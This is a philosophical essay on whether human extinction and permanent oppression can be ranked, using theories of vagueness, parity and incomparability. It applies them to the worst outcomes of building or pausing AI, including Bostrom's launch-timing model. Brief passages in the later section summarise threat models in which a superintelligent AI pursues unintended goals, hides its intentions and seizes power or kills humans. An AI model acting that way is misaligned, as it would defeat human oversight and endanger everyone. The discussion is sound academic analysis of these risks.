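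Epistemicism has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic. If E is worse than, better than or equal to O, then one of those three claims is true. Epistemicism can also answer why *w* should range from exactly 0.8 to exactly 1.2 in the weight model, when those limits seem as hard to locate as the point at which E and O tie. Epistemicists can say that the limits are exact and unknowable too, while supervaluationists have to explain this second layer of vagueness or deny that it exists.

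The main difficulty is saying what could make one weight correct. People's use of the word "worse" doesn't seem precise enough to make 0.97 correct rather than 0.98. Someone who believes in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or says may find an exact weight easier to accept, but would still have to explain why we can never know what it is.

### The case for universal comparability

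Dorr and colleagues defend comparability without choosing between these theories of vagueness. They argue that if two things can be assessed by some standard, one must be at least as high by that standard as the other. The condition excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is bluer than a song. If they are right, E is worse than O, O is worse than E, or the two are equally bad.

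Their first argument comes from the inferences people make. Suppose someone says, "E is not as bad as O, so O is worse." The inference sounds valid, and its two halves seem to mean the same thing. But if E and O were incommensurable, the first half would be true and the second false. Inferences of this kind seem valid for any comparative, including "admires more" and "danced more beautifully".

Opponents could reply that anyone who says "as bad as" takes for granted that the two things are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this idea on sentences like "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−". People can naturally say this about two papers with very different strengths, and nobody would object that the speaker had assumed they were comparable. Dorr and colleagues also doubt that people are just generalizing from the many cases in which the inference works, since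 most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that "this is food, so it is not a pecan pie" is a valid inference.

The second argument starts from another natural inference: if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Similarly, if one catastrophe is survivable for a civilization's values and another is not, the first is more survivable in that sense. To apply the inference to badness, suppose that an extinction is terrible but that the same extinction one hour later is not. Now try to find a regime that is incommensurable with both:

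- If the regime is terrible, the later extinction is less bad than the regime.
- If the regime is not terrible, it is less bad than the earlier extinction.

So no regime can be incommensurable with both. But if one extra hour never settles these comparisons, there should be such a regime wherever in the series "terrible" changes to "not terrible". Opponents could call this point an exception, but they would need more exceptions for "very terrible", "extremely terrible" and so on. Dorr and colleagues note that others have used a similar inference to argue that options must be comparable if epistemicism is true.

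Risberg and Carlson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) replies to this second family of arguments and defends the possibility of incomparability. Their reply could succeed without refuting the first family, because those arguments don't depend on a line between "terrible" and "not terrible". *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) also concludes that any two outcomes are comparable, but it argues from two principles about value, "Negative Dominance" and "Personal Good", rather than from how people talk.

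Because of the linguistic arguments, anyone who thinks that E and O are incommensurable has to explain why competent speakers keep making a mistake. But patterns of speech are weaker evidence about extreme and unfamiliar comparisons than about papers and dances. The arguments also don't help us rank E and O. Dorr and colleagues regard apparent cases of incomparability as borderline cases, so they can accept that it is indeterminate which catastrophe is worse.

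### Could we settle it by stipulation?

Chang thinks that hard comparisons cannot be borderline cases, because we may settle a borderline case arbitrarily but not a hard comparison. Suppose a barber gives bald men a discount, and a customer is borderline bald. The barber can decide that he counts as bald, or toss a coin, and nobody can say that the decision gets the facts about baldness wrong. But if a government tossed a coin and announced that extinction was worse than permanent oppression, it would not have answered the question, and people would still want to know which was worse.

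One reply is that stipulation seems out of place because the stakes are high. If surgeons are waiting to remove the organs of a patient who is a borderline case of being dead, it would be outrageous to toss a coin to decide whether the patient is dead, but that doesn't show that "dead" is precise. High stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because stipulation also seems out of place when someone is comparing the taste of coffee with the taste of tea. She can toss a coin to decide which to drink, but not which tastes better.

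A defender of vagueness can say that stipulation would change what "tastes better" means without telling the person comparing the tastes anything she wanted to know. Similarly, a government could stipulate that *w* is 0.9, which would make "extinction is worse" true in the new sense of "worse", but this would give nobody a reason to weigh freedom at 0.9 rather than 1.1. Chang's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that hard comparisons are merely unsettled questions about words. Broome thinks the vagueness also affects what people ought to do, because when it is indeterminate which of two options is better, it can be indeterminate whether choosing either one is permissible, and redefining "better" would not change that.

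## Can catastrophes be roughly equal, on a par or incomparable?

Something other than vagueness may explain why people fail to rank extinction (E) against permanent oppression (O). Perhaps it is plainly false that E is worse than O, false that O is worse than E, and false that they are equally bad. Philosophers who think some pairs of things are like this disagree about what relation holds instead. James Griffin and Derek Parfit called such things roughly equal, Ruth Chang thinks many of them are on a par, and Joseph Raz considered them incomparable.

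### Rough equality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines two things as roughly equal if neither is worse than the other and something better than one need not be better than the other. In Parfit's example, a poet and a novelist are candidates for a literary prize, and a poet slightly better than the first need not be better than the novelist. Parfit concluded that the first poet and the novelist are only roughly equal.

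In everyday speech, "roughly equal" often means that one thing is slightly better than the other, which is a near-tie. We can tell a near-tie from rough equality in Parfit's sense by improving each catastrophe in turn. If E is slightly worse than O, then any improvement to O leaves O less bad than E. If E and O are roughly equal in Parfit's sense, a small improvement to either one may not make it the less bad of the two. Two catastrophes can also be roughly equal in this sense even though an enormous amount depends on which of them happens.

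Parfit later wrote of "imprecise" equality. He thought people expect precision because they picture goodness as a position on a line, which is always precise. He argued that when two things differ greatly in kind, their goodness doesn't correspond to positions on a line or to real numbers. He also denied that imprecision comes from vague concepts or missing information, and said it "is part of what we would know if we knew the full facts". On this view, someone with perfectly precise concepts and a complete description of the regime could still compare E with O only imprecisely.

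It is hard to tell whether rough equality is a new relation or an imprecise form of equality. Chang (2021), in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, interprets Parfit as keeping the three standard relations (better, worse and equal) and giving each a precise and an imprecise form, depending on whether a cardinal scale can measure the values involved. But if imprecise equality is a kind of equality, a large enough improvement to one item should always make that item better. Chang denies that this is true of every pair of items that are on a par.

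### Parity

Chang's best-known example of parity, her fourth relation of value, is the comparison of Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems more creative, and their achievements seem too different to be exactly equal, but she thinks we can still compare them.

If E is on a par with O, then O is on a par with E. Nothing is on a par with itself, because everything is exactly as good as itself. Parity is also not transitive. E can be on a par with O, and O with E+ (the same extinction ten years later), even though E+ is better than E and so not on a par with it.

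To explain parity, Chang compared differences in value to distances. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, but this distance doesn't rank either city above the other. Similarly, the difference in value between two things on a par has a size but no direction. Carlson (2007) objects in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* that the analogy fails. One thing can be heavier or better than another, but no city is "distancier" than another. If the distance reflects something each city has to some degree, such as how far north it is, the difference does have a direction.

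Chang's more recent explanation is that a value can be significant in different ways, which she calls neighborhoods. The Upper West Side and Soho are both good places to live, but in such different ways that an extra coffee bar would improve the Upper West Side without making it better than Soho. E and O could likewise be terrible in different ways, E because it ends human history and O because of what the rest of that history would be like. But someone who thinks E and O are incomparable could agree with this description, so Chang needs a separate argument that they are comparable.

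### The chaining argument

That argument begins with a very bad sculptor, Talentlessi, who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang imagines a series of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last in a single respect. She argues that a small improvement in one respect can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

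We can build a similar chain of catastrophes by starting from O and making the regime gradually harsher. At the far end is H, a regime that tortures everyone for as long as they live. The argument then goes as follows:

1. E is not worse than O, O is not worse than E, and they are not equally bad.
2. H is worse than E, so E and H are comparable.
3. A chain of regimes runs from O to H, and each is slightly harsher than the one before it in one respect.
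4. If E is comparable with one regime in the chain, it is comparable with the regimes next to it.
5. Working back from H, E is therefore comparable with O.
6. Since none of the three standard relations holds between E and O, a fourth one does.

Some people would reject step 2 because they think any human survival is better than extinction. But they would also have to say that O is better than E, so they have already rejected step 1.

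Step 2 involves a trade-off that its counterpart in the example about artists may not. Talentlessi might be easy to compare with Mozart only because he is worse in every way that matters for creativity. But H is not worse than E in every way, because it leaves people alive. Anyone who judges H worse than E has therefore weighed survival against suffering, as they would also have to do to compare E with O.

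The chain in step 3 is easy to imagine if each step adds, say, an hour in a cell for one prisoner. A few small changes might matter far more than their size suggests, such as the one that ends the last private conversation anyone will ever have. But Chang does not claim that her principle about small differences has no exceptions, and we can construct the chain to avoid such steps.

People who believe in incomparability will object to step 4. They have to say that as the regimes get milder, we go from regimes that are worse than E to regimes that have no positive relation to E at all. Chang finds it hard to believe that an hour in a cell could make that difference.

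### Elson's objection

In *Heaps and Chains*, Luke Elson (2014) compares the chaining argument with an obviously bad one: someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so someone with £1 million is not rich. Philosophers call this a sorites argument. Mathematical induction has a similar form and is valid, so the form is not the problem. The argument fails because "rich" is vague, and Elson argues that "comparable with Mozart" may be vague too.

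Chang had anticipated this worry. She replied that if the argument depended on vagueness, hard cases would be borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good", and she had already argued that they are not. (Her point that tossing a coin can't settle a hard comparison belongs to that case.)

Elson grants the point for the sake of argument but thinks it leaves out a possibility. E and O may be *definitely* incomparable even if it is vague where in the chain incomparability begins. Similarly, millionaires are definitely rich, although no exact sum makes a person rich. If incomparability has a vague boundary like this, no single step will seem to cross it, so the principle in step 4 will seem compelling even if it is false.

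Chang could reply that the edge is sharp, so the argument is not a sorites. But then the argument would achieve nothing, because the principle in step 4 rules out a sharp edge between the comparable and the incomparable, and anyone who believed in such an edge would reject that principle from the start.

Elson does not claim to have shown that E and O are incomparable, or even that the chaining argument is definitely a sorites. We know the argument about money fails because we know that people with £1 million are rich. Nobody has similar independent knowledge that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, or that E and O are.

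Defenders of parity face a further difficulty. It sounds about as plausible as step 4 that if a regime is worse than extinction, it would still be worse if one prisoner spent one hour less in a cell. But if we start from H and apply this principle often enough, it follows that O is worse than E, which contradicts step 1. So anyone who accepts steps 1 to 3 has to admit that a series of tiny changes can take us from regimes that are worse than E to regimes that are not. Defenders of parity can reply that moving from "worse" to "on a par" only replaces one relation with another, while moving from "worse" to "incomparable" removes every relation, which is a more drastic change. The argument depends on whether that difference is enough to make step 4 true when the similar principle is false.

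Chang's 2022 chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's collection returns to vagueness, but it again argues against the view that hard cases are borderline cases of the standard relations. Her 2021 paper is more useful here because it includes an argument that uses the principle about small differences only once. The argument concerns populations with good lives, but it also works for regimes. Suppose one regime imprisons 8 billion people, and a second imprisons 12 billion in slightly milder conditions. A third imprisons 12 billion in the same conditions as the first, and is worse than both. Since the third is worse than the first, the two are comparable. The third differs from the second only in being slightly harsher, so by the principle the second is comparable with the first too.

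This version relies on one small step rather than a million, so it is less exposed to Elson's objection. But it applies only when a small change in one respect makes one catastrophe easy to compare with the other, and no small change does this for E and O.

### Incomparability

Raz treated two items as incomparable when none of the three standard relations (better, worse or equal) holds between them. Chang requires more, because she thinks a fourth relation might still hold. She finds serious problems in all seven arguments for incomparability that she examines, though she grants that incomparability might exist anyway.

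Some claims that sound like incomparability are rankings. Griffin used "trumping" for the case in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A person who says that no amount of oppression could be as bad as extinction is ranking extinction as worse.

Two things may also be impossible to compare because the standard doesn't apply to one of them. We can't compare E with O in how fairly the courts treat defendants, because there are no courts after extinction. Philosophers call this noncomparability and mostly ignore it, since choosing a different standard solves the problem.

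E and O may be incomparable if no standard covers both the loss of humanity's future and the misery of people living under the regime. Chang doubts that anything is better than anything else "all things considered", and takes that phrase to stand in for a more specific respect, such as justice or well-being. If no such respect includes both kinds of harm, the question of which catastrophe is worse overall has no answer.

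But this reason would apply to every comparison between extinction and oppression, including the easy ones. Almost everyone thinks extinction is worse than a regime that does nothing worse than ban a harmless hobby, and many would say that H is worse than extinction. Those judgments rely on some standard that covers both kinds of harm. A defender of incomparability therefore does better to confine it to the middle of the range. According to Chang, most people who believe in incomparability would accept such limits. They might call a mediocre musician and a mediocre physicist incomparable in creativity, but they would agree that the musician is less creative than Einstein.

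If incomparability is limited in this way, it fits the same pattern of judgments as parity. On both views, the mildest regimes are better than E, the harshest are worse, and those in between are neither better nor worse than E, nor equally bad. We can't learn which view is right from more examples of the same sort, so definitions that separate the two relations would help.

### Which preferences are permissible?

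Rabinowicz provides such definitions by developing an idea of Joshua Gert's. He starts from the view that to be valuable is to be something people ought to favor. One thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. Sometimes more than one attitude is permissible, and two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

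Suppose there are only two permissible ways to rank the catastrophes from best to worst. One is E+, E, O, and the other is O, E+, E. E+ is above E in both rankings, so E+ is better than E. O is below both E and E+ in the first ranking and above both in the second, so O is on a par with each of them.

Rabinowicz's model resembles the earlier model of vagueness, in which the weight *w* of lost freedom could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2. In that earlier model, each weight gives a possible precise meaning of "worse", so "E is worse than O" is neither true nor false. Rabinowicz instead treats each weight as giving a preference that it is permissible to have. "E is worse than O" is then false, because nobody is required to prefer O.

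Rabinowicz uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, rather than a judgment that it is better. If it meant such a judgment, a person who knew that E and O were on a par could not prefer either without contradicting what she knew.

On Rabinowicz's account, two things are incomparable if it is impermissible to prefer either one or to be indifferent between them. *Sophie's Choice* might be an example, because it may be as wrong for the mother to prefer that one child be saved as to be indifferent. Rabinowicz isn't sure that there are any real cases. E and O don't seem to be incomparable in this sense, because a person who thinks hard about them and ends up leaning toward one doesn't seem to have done anything wrong, and neither does someone who ends up with no leaning. Rabinowicz's definition of parity allows both responses. But anyone who thinks it is always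 wrong to prefer human extinction to human survival will reject this description of E and O, and should say that O is better.

Someone comparing two things can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no settled attitude. At least one of these attitudes must be permissible, which allows fifteen combinations. Four of them count as parity, and some of the others have no familiar name. In the weight model, an extinction that scores −80 ranks above O at every weight except 0.8, where the two tie. It is permissible to prefer that extinction or to be indifferent, but not to prefer O. The extinction is therefore not better than O, and the two are not equally bad, on a par or incomparable. If Rabinowicz is right, Chang's four relations don't cover every case in which two things are comparable.

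It might seem simpler to give each catastrophe a range of values and call one better than another when its whole range is higher. In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang proves that this cannot represent parity. We can see the difficulty by adding O+, a slightly milder version of O. Suppose E+ is better than E and O+ is better than O, but E+ is not better than O and O+ is not better than E. Then:

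- The top of E's range is below the bottom of E+'s range, because E+ is better than E.
- The bottom of E+'s range is no higher than the top of O's, because E+ is not better than O.
- The top of O's range is below the bottom of O+'s, because O+ is better than O.
- The bottom of O+'s range is no higher than the top of E's, because O+ is not better than E.

Together these imply that the top of E's range is below itself. Rabinowicz avoids the contradiction by using whole rankings, which show how the catastrophes compare at each weight.

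### Carlson's definition

Erik Carlson defines parity using only the relation "better than", without mentioning preferences or permissions. He first defines an intermediate relation, "almost better than". An extinction C is almost better than O if, for example, C is not better than O but everything better than C is better than O.

In Carlson's sense, E and O are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third outcome is better than one of them and almost better than the other. They are also on a par if neither is better and some third outcome is worse than one of them, while the other is almost better than that third outcome. In the weight model, the extinction that scores −80 meets the first condition. It is better than E, which scores −100, and almost better than O. It is not better than O, because the two tie when *w* is 0.8, but anything better than it is better than O at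 every weight.

The definition reflects Carlson's idea that things on a par must be fairly similar in value, so that something much better than one is also better than the other. E and O pass this test if extinction after a million good years is better than O. As the extinction comes later, it should at some point reach the boundary of being better than O. Carlson handles scales that have no smallest step by grouping outcomes into very fine grades.

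Someone who believes in limited incomparability can accept everything Carlson says about which outcomes are better than which, and still say that E and O are incomparable. To rule this out, Carlson uses the chaining argument. An extinction very slightly better than C is better than O, and therefore comparable with it, so C should be comparable with O too. Carlson admits that a committed opponent of parity will reject that step, and he claims only that his definition describes parity correctly if it exists. Elson's objection therefore matters here too, because without the chaining argument the definition identifies a pattern among outcomes but doesn't show that they are comparable.

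### Can more victims settle it?

The regime in O could have far more victims than the 8 billion people that extinction would kill, especially if it lasted for thousands of years. Chang thinks that some pairs remain on a par however much one side grows, which philosophers call persistent parity. If extinction and O are such a pair, even a very large number of victims would not settle which is worse.

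The idea comes from a puzzle discussed in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz 2018). Imagine a series of painful experiences, each slightly milder than the one before but so much longer that it seems worse. Yet the last, a very long period of mild pain, seems better than the first, a period of agony. One solution is that somewhere in the series, an experience is on a par with the one before it instead of worse. The two must then remain on a par however much longer we make the milder one, because otherwise we could lengthen it until it was worse and rebuild the puzzle.

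Chang agrees that a large enough change can sometimes end parity, as when a big raise makes one of two careers better. But she thinks parity can sometimes persist however much we add to one side. Her example compares sixty-five years of excruciating torture with seventy years of slightly milder torture, both of which destroy any chance of a normal life. She argues that once pain has done this, extra years don't make the experience worse, although less intense pain would still make it better. The two experiences are then on a par, and would remain so however many years we added to the second.

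The same reasoning is hard to accept when the extra suffering happens to other people. If a regime already tortures 8 billion people, torturing another billion in the same way surely makes the outcome worse, even if all 9 billion lives are ruined. Chang makes a similar claim about happier cases, that a billion people living at subsistence level are on a par with a billion and a hundred thousand living at that level. Applying this claim to catastrophes would also cast doubt on the small-improvement test, since an extra hour of life or an hour less of suffering is also a change in quantity.

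Parity between E and O could persist without this claim. Suppose the regime's victims increase from 8 billion to 16 billion, then to a trillion. Each version of O can be worse than the one before while all of them remain on a par with E, because parity doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. On Rabinowicz's account, parity can survive any increase only if some permissible ranking limits how much numbers count. If O's score in the weight model is proportional to the number of victims, an increase of more than a quarter puts O below −100 at every permissible weight, which makes it worse than E. But on some permissible ranking, each new victim might lower O's score by less than the one before, so that it never falls to −95. It would then be permissible to prefer O to E however many people the regime oppressed.

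Chang worries that if Rabinowicz permits enough rankings to make parity persist, he will also have to permit some that reverse seemingly clear comparisons, so those pairs will count as on a par too. But she concedes that believers in incomparability could borrow her explanation of persistence. Persistence therefore helps little in deciding whether E and O are on a par or incomparable. It matters more for how much we can learn from counting victims. If every permissible ranking counts victims without limit, a large enough regime is worse than E. But if even one permissible ranking limits how much victims count, there may be no number of victims that settles whether the regime is worse.

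The table below compares the possible relations between E and O. In every row, E+ is better than E.

| How E and O are related | "E is worse than O" | E+ compared with O | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie, with E slightly worse | True | Better only if ten years more than closes the gap | Yes |
| Exactly equal | False | Better | Yes |
| Vague comparison | Neither true nor false | May be better, or it may still be indeterminate | Yes |
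| Roughly equal | False | May still be roughly equal | Yes, but imprecisely |
| On a par | False | May still be on a par | Yes |
| Incomparable | False | May still be incomparable | No |

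## How do the worst outcomes of building and pausing AI compare?

Extinction (E) and permanent oppression (O) represent a longer list of outcomes that people fear from building or pausing AI. A worst-case rule depends on which of these outcomes is worst for each option, and some pairs on the list are much easier to rank than E and O.

### Fears about building

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction if developers used anything like current methods. Scher and colleagues give a similar argument for their proposed halt. A training process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in a modern AI system until the system behaves well, and nobody can edit those numbers to give it a particular goal. The system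 may therefore pursue something its developers never wanted. If it were capable enough to take power from humans permanently, it might kill them deliberately, for example to stop them from making a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't require human survival.

Scher and colleagues also worry about wars, engineered diseases and police states, but they think humanity could probably survive those. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

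A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. These doubts are about how likely extinction is, so they matter to maximin only if they show that extinction is not a realistic outcome.

Building could lead to O as well as extinction (E). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could let a rival get ahead, start a war, or end with humans losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues add that if someone built a superintelligence that followed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control it, and little would prevent them from ruling permanently.

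### Fears about pausing

The 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates a 10% to 50% chance of a very long pause, meaning legal limits with no fixed end date that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market. One precedent it cites is Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to phase out nuclear power. A temporary AI pause could also last much longer than planned if developers had to prove that a system was safe before the pause could end. Such a proof could take decades or longer because an AI might hide its intentions.

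Enforcement would get harder over time. A country that broke the agreement could become immensely rich, so a lasting pause would probably need a world government, and creating one might mean going to war with countries that refused to join. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000%, about ten years of progress could cancel the increase. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published ideas, so preventing them would mean policing what researchers tell each other. The essay tentatively concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. This is the most detailed account of how a pause could lead to O.

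Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move into secret or military programs. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends. A pause would also prolong exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped reduce. Any of these could end in extinction. A short moratorium could instead become a permanent ban, under which life goes on much as now but nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence.

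Scher and colleagues accept that their halt might last for decades and that governments could abuse the monitoring it requires. They would limit the risk of abuse by defining the monitoring powers narrowly and having several countries control them. The halt could end once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems.

Together, these fears imply that either building or pausing AI could lead to E or O, so applying maximin may require comparing two versions of the same catastrophe.

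### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is on course to die too. He thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse aging, and he compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

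His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without superintelligence, he estimates that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, roughly the current risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007). If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

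Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching increases average remaining life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. Even at a 90% risk of extinction, launching gives people an average of 140 years, compared with 40 if nobody launches.

The break-even risk depends on how much a successful launch would extend life. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom also allows for changes in the quality of life. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year now, they would count as 120, and the break-even risk would rise to 67%.

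A more detailed model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year before the launch. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk of extinction has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, which makes *r* about 0.051. The best time to launch is then in about nine years, when the risk is 32%. People can expect 774 more years on average, compared with 700 if the launch happens immediately.

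In this model, very fast safety progress favors launching early because the launch soon becomes safe, and very slow progress does too because waiting achieves little. The best waiting time is longer if people value each extra year of life less than the one before, and shorter if they give priority to the worst off, who include the old and the sick. Bostrom also expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study a finished system, so he suggests developing AI quickly and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar trade-off between safety progress and exposure to danger, but defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

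### Expected years and worst cases

Bostrom compares expected years of life for people who already exist. Comparing worst cases instead gives the opposite result on the same numbers. The worst outcome of launching now is zero more years for everyone, while never launching gives people an average of 40 more years. Maximin therefore selects never launching, even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion.

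Maximin ranks never launching best, even if waiting allows time for safety research. If a launch in nine years kills everyone, people will have had an average of about eight more years, which is better than the zero from a fatal launch now but worse than the 40 from never launching. The worst outcome improves as the launch gets later, so maximin always ranks a later launch above an earlier one.

By Bostrom's figures, the worst outcomes of building and pausing AI differ by 40 years of life per person, or 320 billion years for 8 billion people, though the slogan "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" may suggest that they are equally bad. The difference looks like a near-tie only on a scale that includes 1,400-year lives, where 40 years is less than 3% of the range. For someone who doesn't expect such long lives to be possible, those 40 years are her whole remaining life.

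The 40 years are what people can expect under a pause if nothing unusual goes wrong, so they aren't the worst outcome of a pause either. A murderous regime or a pandemic that AI could have prevented would leave people with fewer years.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Most of the published criticism concerns what the model leaves out. Jan Kulveit, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #156 Part 2*, objects that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favors a later launch but concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. That reply covers only people already alive. Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead!* that many people also care about future generations, a preference the model gives no weight. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population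 should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom also told Kulveit that he would not argue that the restriction to existing people is correct, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. Oliver Habryka objects that the paper treats the restriction as a reasonable basis for society's decisions, and argues that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom's paper does say that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His qualifications make the 97% figure much less relevant to the choice between building and pausing, because he doesn't claim that only existing people matter.

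The figure of 1,400 years has also drawn criticism from Mowshowitz, who thinks it makes no sense to apply the current death rate of healthy 20-year-olds to a world with superintelligence. But the break-even risk isn't very sensitive to this figure, and would still be 80% if a successful launch gave people only 200 more years of life. A breakthrough in anti-aging medicine without superintelligence would matter more for timing, and Bostrom agrees that it could justify a much longer wait. One commenter on the paper objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is.

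The most important omission for a worst-case rule is any outcome worse than death. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper fears that powerful people will use obedient AI to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. Someone replied that servitude has no economic purpose once machines do every job better than humans, and others answered that some people enjoy dominating others. If this outcome is realistic, the worst result of building may be worse than E. Bostrom's basic model, however, would rank servitude above E, because people in servitude who never age would live many more years.

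### Who and what counts?

These outcomes rank differently in different respects. The table below compares immediate extinction with two bad results of a pause: a permanent ban on superintelligence in a world otherwise like ours, and O.

| Respect of comparison | Extinction and a permanent ban | Extinction and O |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people now alive | Extinction is worse by about 40 years per person | Extinction is worse, but by less if the regime shortens lives |
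| Number of people who will ever live | Extinction is far worse | Extinction is far worse |
| Amount of future suffering | The ban is worse, because ordinary suffering continues | O is far worse |

If only people now alive count, extinction and a permanent ban differ mainly in timing, since everyone now alive dies in both. That difference shrinks the later extinction comes, and it disappears if extinction comes after everyone now alive has died of other causes, even though humanity ends in one outcome and continues in the other. Mowshowitz repeats Yung's objection that a person who cares only about existing people's lifespans should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one more second of life for everyone. Such a person considers infertility and the continuation of humanity equally good, so the extra second would decide between them.

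The two worst outcomes differ enormously for anyone who counts future generations. Longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority, increasingly stress risks that could prevent future generations from being born, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it reduced the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. On that view, the 40 years that people now alive would lose hardly matter compared with everyone who would never be born.

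*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* disputes Bostrom's 2003 argument and attributes four assumptions to him: twice as many resources are twice as good, new people can replace existing ones without moral loss, a long delay would not make the eventual civilization less valuable, and future benefits count as much as present ones. It finds the assumption about delay especially weak, because human values might drift over a million years just as AI values might go wrong. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, by another critic, also rejects the reasoning Bostrom made famous.

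These objections reduce the difference between extinction and a permanent ban, but they don't reverse it. Someone who gives future people only a little weight, and thinks their lives would be worth living, still has an additional reason to consider extinction worse. Those who would consider the ban worse are mainly people who care above all about preventing suffering.

A ban leaves a whole human future that extinction would destroy. The two could still look almost equally bad to someone who expects superintelligence to help humanity settle other galaxies. If that future would contain a billion times as many people as a future on Earth, both a ban and extinction lose nearly all of what was possible. As with Bostrom's 40 years, the difference seems small only because the best outcome is so large, and maximin doesn't use the best outcome to compare the worst ones.

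### Survival with very low wellbeing

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh describes a bad outcome of building AI in which humans survive. AI systems might compete with people for resources and leave them with very little. She suggests that average wellbeing could then be so low that the outcome is "on a par with human extinction or serious and widespread autonomy loss".

Vredenburgh uses the phrase to argue that this outcome should count as an existential threat. She doesn't say whether she means it is exactly as bad as extinction or on a par with it in Chang's sense. The small-improvement test could help tell these apart. Someone who doubts that slightly more food for every survivor would make survival better than extinction has a reason to deny that the two outcomes are exactly equally bad.

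How the two outcomes compare also depends on the respect in which we compare them. We can't compare their average wellbeing, because after extinction there is nobody left to average over. In total wellbeing, survival is better if the survivors' lives are worth living overall and worse if they aren't, so the outcomes tie only if those lives are exactly neutral overall. Parity is more plausible if we care about both whether humanity continues and how well people live, but have no exact rate for trading one against the other.

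Vredenburgh was responding to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, whose definition of existential risk covered extinction and the loss of autonomy but not low wellbeing. In their reply, the three accept this omission but doubt that low wellbeing is a likely outcome. They ask why AI systems that pursued resources hard enough to reduce humans to subsistence would stop there and not take the rest. They concede that humans might also become very poor by spending vast resources on controlling AI.

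This reply gives a reason to expect extinction rather than misery, but it doesn't show which is worse. If misery is a realistic outcome of building and is worse than extinction, anyone applying maximin has to compare that misery with the worst outcome of a pause. That may be easier than comparing E with O, because people survive both the misery and the regime, so we can ask which group lives worse.

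### What surveys can tell us

Surveys help little in ranking these catastrophes, because they usually measure how likely people think an outcome is or combine several outcomes in one question. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their questions combined extinction with severe disempowerment, so the answers can't show which outcome respondents considered worse.

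Polls of the public have a similar limitation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters may rank AI low because they think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it, so the ranking doesn't show that they consider extinction a minor harm.

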